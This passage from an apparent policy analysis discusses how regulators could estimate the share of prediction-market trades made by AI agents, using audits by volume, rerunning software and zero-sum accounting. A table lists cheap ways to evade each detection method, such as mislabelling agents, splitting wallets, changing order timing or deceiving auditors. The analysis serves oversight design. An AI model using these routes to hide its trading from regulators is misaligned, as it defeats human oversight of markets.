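On a market like Kalshi, the 1,000 trades would come from at most about 600 accounts, because many would belong to the same large traders. Asking about one trade would also be less intrusive than fully auditing a trader's strategy. Intrusiveness matters politically. In 2000, the IRS replaced a programme that required documents for every item on a tax return because Congress opposed it.

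The true uncertainty would be larger than the table shows. If auditors recognised only 60–95% of the AI trades they examined and never wrongly flagged others, the 20% estimate would become a range of 21–33%. Some traders might also refuse to answer or be impossible to trace. If the regulator could investigate only 900 of the 1,000 trades and found 180 by AI agents, the share would be between 18% and 28%, depending on how many of the other 100 were also by AI agents.

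Auditors could improve their detection rate by rerunning the software. If an operator claimed that a program with fixed rules had chosen a trade, auditors could give the program the same market data and check whether it placed the same order. A match would not always rule out AI involvement, because a language model could have written the rules the night before.

### What it costs to avoid each method

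A trader who knows how a method works can often avoid it cheaply.

| Method | How to avoid it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Don't answer | None |
| Compulsory label | Label the agent as a fixed-rule program | Risk of a penalty |
| Statistical detector | Change the size and timing of orders | Low for slow agents, high for those that need speed |
| Rules for spotting bots on a public ledger | Pause every day or use more wallets | Very low |
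| Outage study | Pay for a second AI service | Low |
| Capture-recapture | Stay off both lists | Low if the lists rely on any of the methods above |
| Zero-sum accounting | Earn the money in another market | The profit available in this one |
| Random audit by volume | Trade less, leave the regulator's reach or deceive the auditor | Lost profit or risk of a penalty |

Zero-sum accounting is hard to evade because every profit appears in some account, whoever owns it. An operator who spreads $1 million of winnings over 50 wallets makes each wallet less noticeable but does not change the total. Someone who buys both sides of a contract with different wallets raises the upper limit on hidden profits, because the winning wallet's gain counts towards the total. But the limit covers all unexplained winners together, so it may be far above what AI agents earned.

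Using several accounts doesn't help a trader escape an audit by volume either. A trader responsible for 0.1% of volume has a 63% chance that at least one of its trades is among 1,000 picked at random, whether it uses one account or 50. For a trader with 0.01%, the chance is about 10%. A trader can lower this chance only by trading less.

The main risk is therefore that traders, especially manipulators, will deceive the auditor. A false answer from one very large trader could distort the result, because that trader might account for many of the audited trades.

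A regulator may be unable to audit anonymous wallets that trade directly on a blockchain, but zero-sum accounting still works for on-chain prediction markets because the ledger records every wallet's gains. For tokens, whose holders can all gain or lose together as shareholders can, neither audits nor zero-sum accounting sets a useful limit.
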